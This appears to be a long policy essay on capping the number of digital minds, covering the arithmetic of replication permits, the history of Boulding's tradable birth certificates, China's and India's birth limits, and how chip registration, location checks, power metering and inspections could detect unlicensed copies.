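Suppose the law allows *K* minds to exist at once and the average mind lives *L* years. If the population stays at the cap, about *K*/*L* minds die each year, so as many new ones may replace them. A cap of ten billion allows 125 million new minds a year if minds live for 80 years on average, and one million if they live for 10,000.

The same arithmetic applies to people who stop ageing. HedWeb, the website of the philosopher David Pearce, argues that any society that cures ageing will have to control reproduction, and that colonising the galaxy or moving into computers would raise the limit but not remove it.

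The cap need not stay fixed. If it rises by a fraction *g* each year, births can rise to *K*(1/*L* + *g*) a year.

| Average lifespan | Births a year, cap fixed at ten billion | Births in the first year, cap rising 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 80 years | 125 million | 325 million |
| 1,000 years | 10 million | 210 million |
| 10,000 years | 1 million | 201 million |

For minds that live a very long time, nearly all births come from the growth of the cap. Arguments about reproduction in such a society would be about the cap's growth rate, *g*, since one extra percentage point adds 100 million births a year.

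The formula allows more births when lives are shorter. If minds live three hours on average, it allows 29 trillion births a year, so creators could get more permits by ending lives sooner. The regulator can prevent this by issuing permits as if every mind lived to some long standard age. Deleting minds early would then leave the population below the cap without freeing up permits.

Daly thought that finding the best population size was a difficult problem of ecology and ethics, and that learning to keep the population steady near its present size mattered more. He also wanted a wide margin between the load on the environment and the most it could bear, and rules that governments could tighten gradually. His advice on the margin and on gradual tightening needs changing for minds that can be copied. A human population at half its maximum, growing by 1 per cent a year, takes 70 years to use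 up the margin, while one that doubles every month takes a month.

Lowering the cap also takes effect much more slowly when lives are long. Suppose a government finds that its cap is 10 per cent too high and stops all births. With 10,000-year lives, deaths would take about a thousand years to correct the error. The only faster remedies would be to pause or delete existing minds, or to run them on fewer resources. A cautious government would therefore start with a low cap and raise it later.

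### Boulding's certificates for children

The economist Kenneth Boulding proposed tradable birth permits for humans in 1964. *Population Policy through Tradable Procreation Entitlements* (de la Croix and Gosseries, 2006) quotes his scheme. Each girl approaching maturity would receive a certificate for 2.2 children, or whatever number would keep the population steady. The figure is slightly above two because some children die before they can become parents. Boulding divided the certificate into units worth a tenth of a child, which he called "deci-children". A woman would need ten of them for each legal child, and she could buy them, inherit them or receive them as gifts.

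A woman with two children would have two units left over, so five such women could together sell a sixth the right to an extra child. Boulding expected the rich and people especially fond of children to buy, and the poor, nuns and "maiden aunts" to sell. He thought incomes would slowly even out, because the rich would have many children and become poor, while the poor would have few and become rich. Ideally, people would want no more children than the quota allowed, and the price would be zero. If the price rose very high, the state could give grants to deserving people who couldn't afford a child. He admitted that the proposal had so far only amused people, but he was serious about it and believed that no other scheme would combine so little social control with so much individual liberty.

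The demographer David Heer pointed out in 1975 that the certificates keep the number of children per woman near replacement, but the size of a population also depends on death rates and migration. He suggested that the government buy permits on the market to correct for changes in deaths and migration and to offset babies born without a licence. People under 35 could lend their units to the government and earn interest, which would encourage them to delay having children. A mother whose child died before turning 18 would receive enough units to have another. To deal with early deaths, Daly instead proposed issuing certificates at birth and letting people bequeath them, so that the parents of a girl who died young could use hers.

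Heer's rule gives parents a free permit if their child dies before turning eighteen. This would backfire with digital minds, because a company could delete a copy just before its eighteenth birthday and use the free permit to replace it with the newest edition. Restoring a lost mind from its last saved state is a better remedy and needs no permit.

Daly's version combines birth licences with government-auctioned quotas for extracting basic resources, a minimum income, and a maximum for income and wealth. He preferred quotas to taxes because he thought a tax changes what people use without limiting the total. A tax on copies would not limit their number either. Hanson's contract lawyers cost 10,000 dollars a year to run. If each copy were also taxed 10,000 a year, copying would stop when the wage fell to 20,000, but the number of lawyers at that wage would grow with demand for legal work.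 A quota would fix the number of lawyers and let their wage vary.

Vettese (2020), in *Against steady-state economics*, accuses Daly of Malthusianism and of a misplaced faith in markets. The charge of Malthusianism is much weaker when applied to minds whose numbers really can double every month. The objection to markets becomes more serious, because companies as well as parents would want to buy permits for digital minds.

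### Who gains when people can trade permits

Daly agreed with Boulding that trade in permits would reduce inequality, because everyone would receive the same new asset, rich families would spread their income over more children, and poor families would spread theirs over fewer. De la Croix and Gosseries reply that inequality won't necessarily fall just because the asset is handed out equally, and that it isn't clear why the rich would have more children under the scheme.

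They tested the idea with a model of skilled and unskilled households. Each household chooses its consumption *c*, its number of children *n* and its spending *e* on each child's education, to get the highest value of

ln *c* + *γ* ln(*n π*(*e*)),

where *π*(*e*) is the chance that a child becomes skilled and *γ* is the weight that parents give to children. Raising a child takes a fixed share of a parent's time. An hour costs a skilled parent more in lost wages, so skilled households have fewer children and spend more on educating each one.

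The journal version, de la Croix and Gosseries (2009), reports that permits benefit the rich when they are cheap and the poor when they are expensive. When permits are cheap, unskilled families still want more children than their share allows, so they buy permits from skilled families. When the price is high enough, unskilled families have fewer children and sell their permits. Limiting births also raises the average education of the next generation. Giving countries permits in proportion to their existing birth rates, a method called grandfathering, would redistribute even more, since poor countries tend to have higher birth rates.

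These results depend on children being an expense. Boulding's scheme tends to equalise wealth because rich parents who buy permits and raise many children become poorer. A copy that works can earn more than it costs, so an investor who buys permits for profitable copies would become richer and could buy more, which would widen inequality. Sellers would still gain from a high price, but they would be selling an asset that keeps producing income for the buyer. Grandfathering favours poor countries in the model, but among digital minds it would favour whoever had made the most copies before the rules began.

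### Four ways to hand out permits

The government could give every existing mind an equal share of the permits. With a fixed cap and 80-year lives, each mind would get one eightieth of a permit a year. Equal division is a fair starting point for an asset that nobody produced, and if holders can sell their shares, the permits go to those who value them most. Without trade, the rule barely works for long-lived minds, since a mind expecting to live 10,000 years would have to save its shares all that time to make one copy.

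An auction would allocate the permits to roughly the same holders, but the state would receive the money. Daly wanted to spend the receipts from his resource auctions on the minimum income. If a government divided its permit receipts equally among everyone, the result would be much the same as giving everyone equal shares to sell. However, a later government might find it easier to stop a payment than to confiscate permits.

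Auctions and tradable shares are efficient only in the sense that permits go to the highest bidders. A company bids according to what it expects a mind to earn, which may have little to do with how good the mind's life will be. A couple who wanted a child would also have to outbid the company. The obvious fix is to reserve some permits for people who want to raise children and require a welfare licence for the rest.

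A lottery gives poor and rich applicants the same chance, but it lowers output if winners can't resell their permits. If the average applicant's copy would earn 20,000 dollars a year and the best would earn 50,000, a lottery without resale loses 30,000 dollars a year on a typical permit. If winners can resell, the permits go to the same buyers as in an auction, but the lottery winners get the money. The rules also have to specify who may enter, because with one ticket per mind, a lineage of a thousand copies would have a thousand chances.

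Under the simplest rule, each mind that dies may have one successor, so the population can't rise and nobody has to calculate *K*/*L*. But every lineage would keep the share of the population it had when the rule began, and a newcomer could enter only by taking a place from an existing lineage. If a legislature announced the rule a year in advance, a lineage that doubled every month could grow 4,096-fold before it took effect. Legislators could base the shares on a date before the announcement, but this would penalise people who had copied themselves lawfully. The rule also encourages owners to delete an ageing mind early and replace it with a more productive one.

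### Whether copies get permits of their own

Boulding gave a certificate to every girl, including the extra daughters of women who had bought additional units. This is harmless among humans, because a generation takes decades and the grandparents eventually die. Digital minds could pass through many generations before anyone died, so permits at the human replacement rate would hold their population steady only if each new copy had to wait until a mind died. Suppose ten billion minds and every new copy each receive one lifetime permit, and everyone uses theirs within a month. The population grows by ten billion every month and reaches 130 billion after a year. With 1.1 permits each, the lower of Boulding's figures for a scheme that included men, it reaches about 245 billion.

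Giving copies no permits would stop this growth, but a copy starts out identical to a mind that does have them. Bostrom and Shulman propose that two beings with the same abilities and experience have the same moral status, even if they came into existence in different ways. But they say the ease of copying may justify special rules for reproduction, and that a state might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies to make the crime less attractive. This is a reasonable defence of rules for illegal copies, or for digital minds as a group, but a less convincing reason to deny a lawful copy something that its identical original keeps.

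A better solution is to fix the total number of permits first. The regulator might issue one million permits this year and divide them among all existing minds, including copies. The total stays at one million however many minds claim a share. The remaining problem is that trade would let successful lineages increase both their numbers and their share of future permits. A lineage that makes up 1 per cent of the population receives 1 per cent of each year's permits, but if it buys enough permits to grow to 10 per cent, it receives 10 per cent of every later issue.

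### One share for each lineage

The state could avoid that problem by giving each lineage, instead of each mind, a fixed share of public income and votes. A lineage could make as many copies as it could afford and arrange its internal affairs as it liked, but its public payment and votes would stay the same whether it had one member or a billion.

Suppose each lineage receives 100,000 dollars a year. A mind that never copies itself keeps the whole sum. If it makes 99 copies, each of the hundred members gets 1,000 dollars, which might just cover running costs. The government pays 100,000 dollars in both cases and doesn't need to know how many copies there are. Unlike a population cap, this rule lets each lineage decide how many copies to make and has it bear their cost.

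This rule protects the treasury and lineages that choose to stay small, but does little to protect copies. If 99 lineages have one member each and one has a hundred, then 100 of the 199 minds have a public income of only 1,000 dollars, even though 99 of the 100 lineages are comfortable. As some lineages grow, the typical mind becomes more likely to belong to a crowded one. If its lineage ran out of money, the other members might decide to delete it.

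The law would also have to let members leave, because copies drift apart over time and a mistreated copy needs somewhere to go. If everyone who left received a full new share, the lineage of a hundred could split up completely and collect 10 million dollars a year instead of 100,000. The government could let leavers join another lineage willing to accept them, which would create no new share. Otherwise it would have to limit how many new lineages could form each year, perhaps in line with economic growth. With a million lineages and growth of 2 per cent, 20,000 could form each year. Everyone else who wanted to leave would have to wait, either inside their lineage or paused.

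### What a permit is worth

Suppose a cap keeps wages high, so that a copy earns 50,000 dollars a year and costs 1,000 to run. If the creator can collect the difference, each copy brings in 49,000 dollars a year. By the same arithmetic as for a bond, that income is worth 49,000/0.05, or 980,000 dollars, at a safe return of 5 per cent. Competing buyers would bid the permit up to about that price. In general, if *w* is the yearly wage, *c* the yearly running cost and *r* the safe return, the price is

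*P* = (*w* − *c*)/*r*.

Requiring an endowment bond doesn't change the result. The 20,000-dollar bond covers the running costs, so the creator receives the full 50,000 dollars a year. That income is worth a million dollars, and subtracting the bond leaves 980,000 again.

The price depends on how long the permit lasts and on the rate of return. A permit for a mind that will run for only ten years is worth about 378,000 dollars. In a boom with returns of 100 per cent, even a permanent permit would cost only 49,000 dollars, although the copy would earn as much each year as before.

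The price of a permit also depends on the unit it covers. If a permit covers one running mind at any speed, a buyer can run the copy ten times faster. The copy might then earn 500,000 dollars a year and cost 10,000, which would raise the value of the permit to 9.8 million. Buyers would therefore run each permitted mind as fast as was profitable. A permit for one subjective year removes this incentive, because each subjective year of the copy's work yields 49,000 dollars at any speed.

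Under a tradable resource budget, buyers pay the premium for energy and computing power. Creators would keep bidding for both until running a copy cost about as much as it earned. A new mind without its own allowance would then be back to earning only enough to keep running, however productive it was, and the profit would go to the allowance holders. If the budget is meant to keep minds out of poverty, each mind has to own the allowance it runs on.

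Whether an equal share of the permits provides a useful income depends on how long minds live. With a cap of ten billion minds and 80-year lives, a permit is worth about 960,000 dollars. Each mind receives one eightieth of a permit a year, worth 12,000 dollars, which is twelve times its running costs. With 10,000-year lives, the yearly share is worth 98 dollars.

Boulding hoped for a permit price of zero, which in his scheme would mean that people were content with the number of children they could have. For copies that work for profit, a price of zero would mean that *w* had fallen to *c*, so the population would have reached the Malthusian limit with permits left over. A high price is a sign that the cap is keeping wages up.

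It also makes each place in the population worth taking from somebody else. Under the rule of one successor per death, whoever inherits the vacancy gains 980,000 dollars when a mind dies. An owner could also gain by deleting a mind that earns 30,000 dollars a year and replacing it with one that earns 50,000, since the extra 20,000 a year is worth 400,000 dollars. If the state auctions the vacancies and shares out the proceeds, no individual gains much from a particular death.

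Heer suggested buying permits to offset illegal births. At this price, offsetting a million unlicensed copies would cost 980 billion dollars, and the purchases would push the price higher. Paying people to postpone copying would cost about 49,000 dollars a year for each permit, because that is what they would give up by waiting.

Someone who secretly runs an unlicensed copy gets free what an honest buyer pays 980,000 dollars for. A thousand such copies would be worth 980 million dollars, until the extra labour began to lower wages. A government could reduce what lawful buyers will pay by requiring that every copy keep its own earnings, but someone who ignores the quota would probably ignore that rule too. The reward for cheating comes from the gap between wages and the cost of subsistence. Issuing more permits would shrink that gap, but it would also give up some of what the cap is meant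 to achieve.

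## What happened when states limited human births

No government has tried Boulding's tradable certificates, but China has restricted births since the 1970s. From 1979 to 2015, it limited many couples to one child. China's experience provides by far the most evidence on how an enforced limit on reproduction works. India's sterilisation campaign of 1975 to 1977 also affected millions of people but lasted less than two years.

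The Chinese programme began with a campaign called "later, longer, fewer", which promoted later marriage, longer gaps between births and fewer children. In cities, the government urged women to wait until 25 to marry and men until 28, and it set a limit of two children, compared with three in rural areas (Gietel-Basten, Han and Cheng, 2019, *Assessing the impact of the “one-child policy” in China*). The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have if a given year's birth rates lasted her whole life. *Are only-children different?* reports that it fell from 5.9 in 1970 to 2.7 in 1979. China's leaders wanted it lower still. They aimed to stop population growth at 1.2 billion in 2000, according to The China Story's *Population and the Economy*, but the country overshot that target by about 6 per cent.

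### Who could have a child

Under the new policy, a woman needed official permission for a pregnancy. According to *Illegal births and legal abortions* (Hemminki, Wu and colleagues, 2005), permission depended on the children the couple already had and, in some places, on whether their village or workplace had room in its yearly quota. Rural family planning stations commonly asked married women to come in for a pregnancy test every two or three months. In the 1990s about 300,000 officials ran the system, helped by hundreds of thousands of part-time village workers.

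China's strict one-child rule applied to nearly everyone for only about five years. *China's Local and National Fertility Policies* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2007) found that by the late 1990s, provincial regulations contained 22 grounds for having a second child. A couple might qualify if their first child had a disability, if both parents were only children, or if one parent worked underground in a mine. In 19 provinces, rural couples could have a second child if the first was a girl.

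Gu and colleagues worked out how many children the average couple could have if everyone obeyed the rules. About 35 per cent of the population lived under a one-child rule, 54 per cent under the daughter rule, 10 per cent under a two-child rule and 1 per cent under a three-child rule. Since 48.3 per cent of first births are girls, the daughter rule allowed an average of 1.483 children. The average over the whole population was about 1.38. Adding 6 per cent for child deaths, remarriages and similar cases brings it to 1.47. Actual fertility was close to 1.5 by then, so on average couples were having about as many children as the rules allowed.

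### Fines, targets and forced operations

Couples who promised to stop at one child could get a certificate that gave them a monthly stipend and priority in schooling, health care and housing. Couples who broke the rules could lose 10 to 20 per cent of their wages for 3 to 14 years. At first, births stayed well above what the rules allowed, and the 1990 census found that women were still having more than two children on average.

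The government responded in 1991 with a decree that made officials personally responsible for local birth targets, according to *The Astonishing Population Averted by China's Birth Restrictions* (Goodkind, 2017). Officials who missed their targets could lose their jobs, however good the rest of their record was. Fines also rose to two or three times the average yearly salary in many provinces, and families typically took 7 or 14 years to pay them off. The film director Zhang Yimou paid more than 1.2 million dollars for having two more children than the rules allowed.

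The worst coercion came earlier, during the "shock drives" the government ran from 1980 to 1983. Women were to have a contraceptive device inserted after one birth, couples were to accept sterilisation after two, and third pregnancies were to be aborted. Official statistics for 1983 alone record about 20.7 million sterilisations and 14.4 million abortions. The figures don't separate forced operations from voluntary ones, but officials confined women who resisted abortion and coerced some of them into operating rooms. The campaigns provoked such a backlash that in 1984 the Communist Party asked for less forceful methods and let provinces write more exemptions.

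### How many births the limits prevented

Chinese officials say that the limits prevented about 400 million births. *Is Demography Just a Numerical Exercise?* (Wang, Cai et al., 2018) traces the figure to a study sponsored by the family planning agency. The study extended the 1950 to 1970 trend in birth rates in a straight line to 1998, and counted the difference between the projected and actual births. In 2006 the minister in charge announced a figure of 400 million for 1970 to 2005. Three years later a vice-minister repeated the figure but started the count in 1980, which credited the one-child policy with the results of the 1970s campaign.

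A straight-line projection is a poor forecast because birth rates were falling across much of the developing world. Goodkind, a demographer at the US Census Bureau who published the work independently, used other countries as a guide instead. He projected China's 1970 population forward by age and sex, assuming that fertility fell as it did in Vietnam, or as it did on average in 16 countries with similar birth rates in 1970. The difference between each projection and China's actual population is his estimate of the whole programme's effect. To isolate the effect of the one-child policy, he subtracted the reduction that the 1970s campaign alone would have caused.

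Gietel-Basten and colleagues used a method called synthetic control to estimate what China's fertility would have been without each policy. They used a computer to find a weighted mix of countries that matched China's fertility, income, schooling and life expectancy before the policy began, then took the mix's later fertility as their estimate.

| Estimate | Assumed alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|
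| Official study, to 1998 | Birth rate follows its 1950–1970 trend | 338 million fewer births |
| Goodkind, whole programme to 2015 | Fertility falls as in Vietnam | 360 million fewer people |
| Goodkind, whole programme to 2015 | Fertility falls as in 16 countries | 520 million fewer, about 400 million of them due to the one-child policy |
| Wang and colleagues, one-child policy to 2015 | Goodkind's method with a smaller rebound in 1980 | 130 to 239 million fewer |
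| Gietel-Basten and colleagues, each policy separately | Weighted mix of similar countries | 85 million fewer from the 1970s campaign; no significant effect from the one-child policy |

The estimates for the one-child policy differ so much because nobody knows what Chinese couples would have done in 1980 without it. Wang and colleagues reran Goodkind's projection and found that his figure of 400 million requires fertility to jump from 2.8 to 4.6 children per woman in one year, which they call absurd. With a rebound to 3.0 or 3.5, they got the lower figures in the table, though they think no projection of this kind can give an accurate answer.

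Goodkind (2019), in a *Formal comment* on the synthetic control study, defends a rebound to about 4.0. Many women had postponed children during the 1970s and would have wanted to catch up. The government was also breaking up the collective farms, which had looked after the old and made pregnancies easy to monitor. Couples also rushed to marry once the government relaxed the rules on marriage age. He adds that South Korea makes up three quarters of the mix of countries used to judge the one-child policy. South Korea was growing richer extraordinarily fast, so few countries would make China's limits look less effective by comparison.

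The other disagreement is about economic growth. Wang and colleagues accept that coercion had powerful effects, but they also attribute the fall in fertility to better health, girls' schooling, urbanisation and rising incomes. Thailand had no coercive limits, and its fertility fell to about the same level as China's. Goodkind points to Vietnam, where the fines for breaking a two-child limit were much smaller and fertility settled near two births per woman. But by 2015 China's income per person was more than three times Vietnam's, so Vietnam is weak evidence of what China's fertility would otherwise have been.

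On the available evidence, China's one-child policy could have prevented anywhere from almost no births to several hundred million. Both sides of the debate agree that fertility fell most steeply before the policy began, under looser limits, but they disagree about how voluntary that earlier campaign was.

### Hidden children and missing girls

Parents who wanted a forbidden child could pay the fine or hide the birth. Hiding the birth often helped local officials too, because an unrecorded child didn't count against their targets. Hemminki and colleagues report that penalties on officials led to false reporting, and that families usually registered hidden children later, sometimes as immigrants.

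In *Delayed Registration and Identifying the "Missing Girls" in China* (2016), the economist Yaojiang Shi and the political scientist John Kennedy estimated how common unrecorded births were by comparing the number of births recorded in 1990 with the number of 20-year-olds in the 2010 census. The census counted about 4 million more people, about a sixth of all births in 1990. Deaths can only shrink such a group, and few foreigners settle in China, so most of the extra people must have gone unrecorded as babies.

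Much of the harm fell on the children. *Navigating identity*, a study of Chinese adoptees, explains that families who couldn't pay the fine could not get their child a *hukou*, the household registration that gives access to health care, public schools and marriage. The 2010 census counted about 13 million people without one, roughly 1 per cent of the population. In January 2016 the central government ordered the police to register them all, whether or not their parents had paid.

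Some parents had avoided the limit by giving extra children to other families. The 1991 decree closed that route by encouraging equally harsh penalties for the adopters. According to Goodkind, some parents then abandoned their children, usually daughters. Many of these children went to state orphanages, and foreigners later adopted 120,000 of them.

Other parents used their limited number of births to make sure they had a son. In figures collected by Hemminki and colleagues, China had 107 newborn boys for every 100 girls in 1981, close to the natural ratio, and 117 in 2000. At the higher ratio, about one girl in twelve is missing from the birth records. Some of these girls were hidden, but selective abortion became an important cause once ultrasound scans were widely available, even though China banned their use to find out a baby's sex. The birth limit was not the only reason, since South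 Korea had no limit and its ratio also reached 117, in 1990, as parents who preferred sons had smaller families.

Hidden births also left the government unsure how well its policy was working. The family planning agency rejected the low fertility rate recorded in the 2000 census and insisted that the true rate was higher. *China's fertility change* (Yang, Jiang and Sánchez-Barricarte, 2022) still describes the exact rate as controversial, partly because of unreported children.

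### India's sterilisation campaign

In June 1975 India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared a state of emergency, jailed opponents and censored the press. Her son Sanjay, who held no government office, pushed for mass sterilisation. State governments gave quotas to officials, teachers and police, some of whom lost pay if they brought in too few people. Doctors carried out about 2.6 million sterilisations in the year to March 1976 and more than 8 million in the following year, nearly twice the national target. About three quarters of the second year's operations were vasectomies. The official inquiry, the Shah Commission, recorded 1,774 deaths linked to the operations.

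Gandhi held an election in March 1977 and lost. Her party, Congress, had governed since independence, but it won no seats in Uttar Pradesh or Bihar, two large northern states where resentment of the sterilisation campaign was strong. Voters were also angry about the arrests and the censorship, so nobody can say how much of the defeat was due to sterilisation. The new government made the programme voluntary and renamed it "family welfare". In the next year, sterilisations fell below one million.

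China's leaders also retreated about a year after their most coercive campaign, even though they faced no election. But they kept the limit and resumed strict enforcement in 1991, whereas later Indian governments avoided compulsion on that scale.

### Why births stayed low after China relaxed the limit

China relaxed its limit in steps. From late 2013 a couple could have two children if either parent was an only child, from 2016 every couple could have two, and in 2021 the government allowed three. Births rose by 1.31 million in 2016, according to *The Effect of Family Fertility Support Policies on Fertility*, and then fell every year through 2021, when there were 7.24 million fewer than in 2016. China officially recorded 7.92 million births in 2025, less than half the 2016 number.

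Births might have fallen further if China had not relaxed its birth limits. *The effect of gradually lifting the two-child policy on demographic changes* compares China with a weighted mix of other places between 2011 and 2020. China's birth rate was higher than the mix's by an average of 1.16 per thousand people, or about 1.6 million births a year, but the gain shrank over time.

Goodkind argues that two decades of harsh penalties changed what parents wanted, so that many no longer wished for a second child when they could have one. Basten and Jiang (2015), in *Fertility in China*, had already doubted that the limits were holding back a large unmet demand for children. Both views fit the weak response when the limits were eased, and South Korea, which never had a limit, now has even lower fertility than China. Births are also held down because there are fewer potential mothers. Goodkind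 estimates that most of the births prevented in 2012 were missing because their mothers had never been born.

The agency that ran China's one-child limit made it harder to end. The policy's creators meant it to last 30 years, but it lasted 36. As the 30-year mark approached and scholars proposed phasing the limit out, the agency warned of a rebound in births and publicised its figure of 400 million averted births. Wang and colleagues think the Chinese public saw this as the agency trying to justify its continued existence.

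China's government now pays people to have children. Xinhua's *China to create more friendly environment for childbearing with better childcare services* (2026) reports that since 2025 parents have received 3,600 yuan, about 530 dollars, a year for each child under three, and the last year of kindergarten has been free. By July 2026 the subsidy had reached 25.16 million children, according to People's Daily's *China distributes childcare subsidies to over 25 million babies in 2026* (2026). The legislature is considering a law on childcare services, according to Global Times' *China announces new support measures for childbirth and child-rearing* (2026). The government has also charged value added tax on condoms and contraceptive pills since January 2026. But the subsidy for each child comes to at most about 1,600 dollars over three years, around a fortieth of the 65,000 dollars that Goodkind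 gives as a rough figure for an ordinary family's fine near the end of the one-child era.

### What carries over to digital minds

A limit on digital minds would be much easier to reverse in practice. Stored minds don't need a new generation of mothers, and even if most had lost interest in copying themselves, the few that hadn't could refill the quota within months. But the political obstacles would remain. If permits sold for 980,000 dollars, as in the earlier example, everyone who had bought one would lose money when the government issued more. An agency with thousands of inspectors would also have reasons to oppose change.

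Economic pressure would also work against a limit on copying digital minds. In China, growing wealth gave parents reasons to have fewer children, so the limit reinforced a trend that was already under way. Copying, by contrast, would become more profitable whenever wages rose above running costs. If Wang and colleagues are right that China would have reached low fertility with gentler policies, that doesn't show gentle policies would work on copies. Even on Goodkind's account, China's limits lowered fertility by about half a child per woman after 1990, a tiny change compared with stopping a population from doubling every month.

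Fines on the scale China used would do little to limit the copying of minds. They worked in China partly because children cost their parents money, and few families could also afford a fine of several years' income. But a copy that earns 50,000 dollars a year and costs 1,000 to run would cover a fine of three years' wages in just over three years, and its creator would profit after that.

A limit on numbers can also change which minds people create. Chinese parents who could have only one or two children had more reason to choose a child's sex. A company with a few expensive permits would have a similar reason to create the most productive and obedient minds it could. So the quota would need to come with a welfare licence from the beginning.

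Governments should also be wary of rewarding inspectors for low counts. Chinese officials whose careers depended on birth targets sometimes falsified the numbers, and officials in charge of a data centre could do the same. An amnesty for unregistered digital minds would be riskier than China's amnesty, which registered 13 million existing people. Parents could not have had millions more children in the weeks before it took effect, whereas owners of digital minds could make many copies as soon as they heard that an amnesty was coming.

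The biggest practical difference between limiting births and limiting copies is that a new copy is harder for officials to detect. A pregnancy lasts nine months and becomes visible to neighbours, so a test every three months gives about three chances to discover it. A copy can start work at once, finish a three-hour job and disappear before an inspector arrives. Even births became harder for China to limit after it broke up the collective farms and people no longer worked under common supervision. Digital minds would similarly be easier to monitor in a few large data centres than on millions of privately owned machines.

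However, digital minds need hardware and electricity, which inspectors can measure. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, performs about 10^15 operations a second, the common estimate for a human brain, and draws about 700 watts. Running 13 million hidden minds on such chips, one for each person without a *hukou* in 2010, would take about 9 gigawatts, the output of roughly nine large nuclear reactors, and would be very hard to hide. If each mind needed only 10 watts, all 13 million would use 130 megawatts and could fit inside one large data centre.

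## Detecting unlicensed copying and responding to it

To enforce a limit, an authority has to know roughly how many minds are running. It can look for the machines they run on, which are much harder to hide than the software. A stored mind does nothing without a machine, but it is a file that anyone can hide on a drive or send abroad, so the authority can't count running minds by searching for the software.

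If someone made one unlicensed mind and its lineage doubled every week, it would pass a billion members after 30 weeks, provided its owner could find enough hardware. If each brain-sized mind ran on one chip like Nvidia's H100, the lineage would draw 0.7 megawatts after 10 weeks, about 730 megawatts after 20, and 750 gigawatts after 30, which is the output of about 750 large nuclear reactors. An authority able to detect any hidden site that draws 10 megawatts would find this one in week 14, when it held about 14,000 minds. If each mind needed only 10 watts, the authority would not detect the site until week 20, when it held a million.

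### Registering chips and checking where they are

Checks for unlicensed copying can begin where AI chips are made. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, so governments could require them to number each chip and record who buys it, much like car registration.

The register would have to be nearly complete. Suppose ten billion licensed minds use a tenth of all registered computing power. If 1 per cent of the world's chips are missing from the register, those chips could run another billion minds. The registered chips that do other work could run 90 billion more. The authority therefore needs to know both where the chips are and what they are doing.

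American politicians are already arguing about how to track chips, though their aim is to stop smuggling to China. The Chip Security Act, introduced in 2025, would require a way to verify the location of exported AI chips. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the location could be verified through inspections, statements from the companies, or signals from the chips themselves. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says representatives of Nvidia, an association member, told him privately that the company could do it.

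Location signals rely on the speed of light. A server sends the chip a request and times the reply, which carries a signature that only that chip can produce. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Slow networks can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. To fake a location, a smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key and put it in a device closer to the server. Dorsey (2026) reports in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that engineers have demonstrated this check on H100s.

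The law is still unsettled. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported in July that the Senate's annual defence bill would include the act, but Congress was still negotiating in November. Meanwhile, Nvidia has begun to act on its own and will require certain overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

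Even a perfect location check would not show whether a chip was running one mind, ten minds or none. The American bill also would not let anyone stop a chip remotely. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill, stresses in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill must not be read as requiring a kill switch.

### Inspecting data centres and metering their power

Rehman (2026), who admits to having no legal experience, rightly points out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill requires only "periodic" audits, and that owners who know when inspectors are coming can move illegal chips out beforehand. Surprise visits are better, but they have to be frequent. If inspectors visit each site at random, about once a quarter, a lineage that doubles every week has a 45 per cent chance of going ten weeks without a visit, long enough to grow from one member to 1,024.

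Unlicensed minds are easier to hide from inspectors than chips are. The owner can save the minds, stop running them and start lawful work on the same machines before an arriving inspector gets inside. Inspections would therefore catch few offenders unless the site also kept continuous records that its owner couldn't alter.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests joint monitoring of everything that enters and leaves a data centre, and rates this as feasible within two years. There is a precedent in START, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, which let inspectors continuously watch certain factory gates. Data centres already have fences and cameras, but international inspectors would need access to the cameras, or more likely would install their own, to check that nobody added, removed or modified chips.

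Electricity meters give a rough idea of how much work the chips are doing, but they are less useful where a site mixes old chips with new ones, or AI chips with other kinds. Suppose an owner declares 10,000 minds on old chips that use 1,400 watts each. The owner could secretly run 20,000 minds on new chips that use 700 watts each, and the meter would read 14 megawatts in both cases. Inspectors therefore need both the meter and the chip register.

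*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that includes continuous checking. Inspectors would measure power, heat and network traffic on site to verify how heavily the chips in declared clusters were being used. If a technical body decided that these methods couldn't rule out forbidden uses, the owners would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off.

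The draft is mainly meant to stop the training of new AI models. One proposal is to limit the speed of the connections between chips so that they can run existing models but can't train new ones. That wouldn't help enforce a population cap, because making an unlicensed copy means running an existing mind. Unless the quota covers total computing power, inspectors would also have to tell unlicensed copies apart from permitted work that looks similar.

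### Checking what the chips are running

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give the most detailed account of how one state could check another's use of AI chips. The inspecting state has to confirm that the other state has described its declared work accurately and that it is doing no undeclared work, in either known or hidden data centres. They identify six largely independent methods for doing this, based on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts. For a population cap, the methods would work roughly as follows.

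| Method | How it could expose unlicensed minds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Chips keep a protected log of what they run | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Taps on the network | Devices that both sides have examined compare traffic between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
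| Power and other sensors | Trusted computers repeat samples of the declared work and check that the total fits the power used | Needs separate trusted computers and further research |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report hidden minds | Depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Staff give inconsistent answers | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies find hidden sites | Other states can't easily check the findings |

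Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually become confident in such a system. But engineers have yet to build or stress-test much of the technology, and until they do, a determined state could probably get around the first three methods. The methods that rely on people need less preparation. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill to reward people who report chip smuggling, according to Senator Warner's office (*Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026).

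Whistleblowing would work less well in a data centre whose staff were copies of one mind. If a hundred independent employees each have a 2 per cent chance of reporting a crime, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one will. A hundred recent copies of one such employee would tend to make the same decision, so the chance that any of them reports it might be close to 2 per cent.

An owner could run the same licensed mind in two data centres and show inspectors at both the same valid licence, much as two cars can carry the same number plate. To detect this, the authority would have to compare the sites at the same moment.

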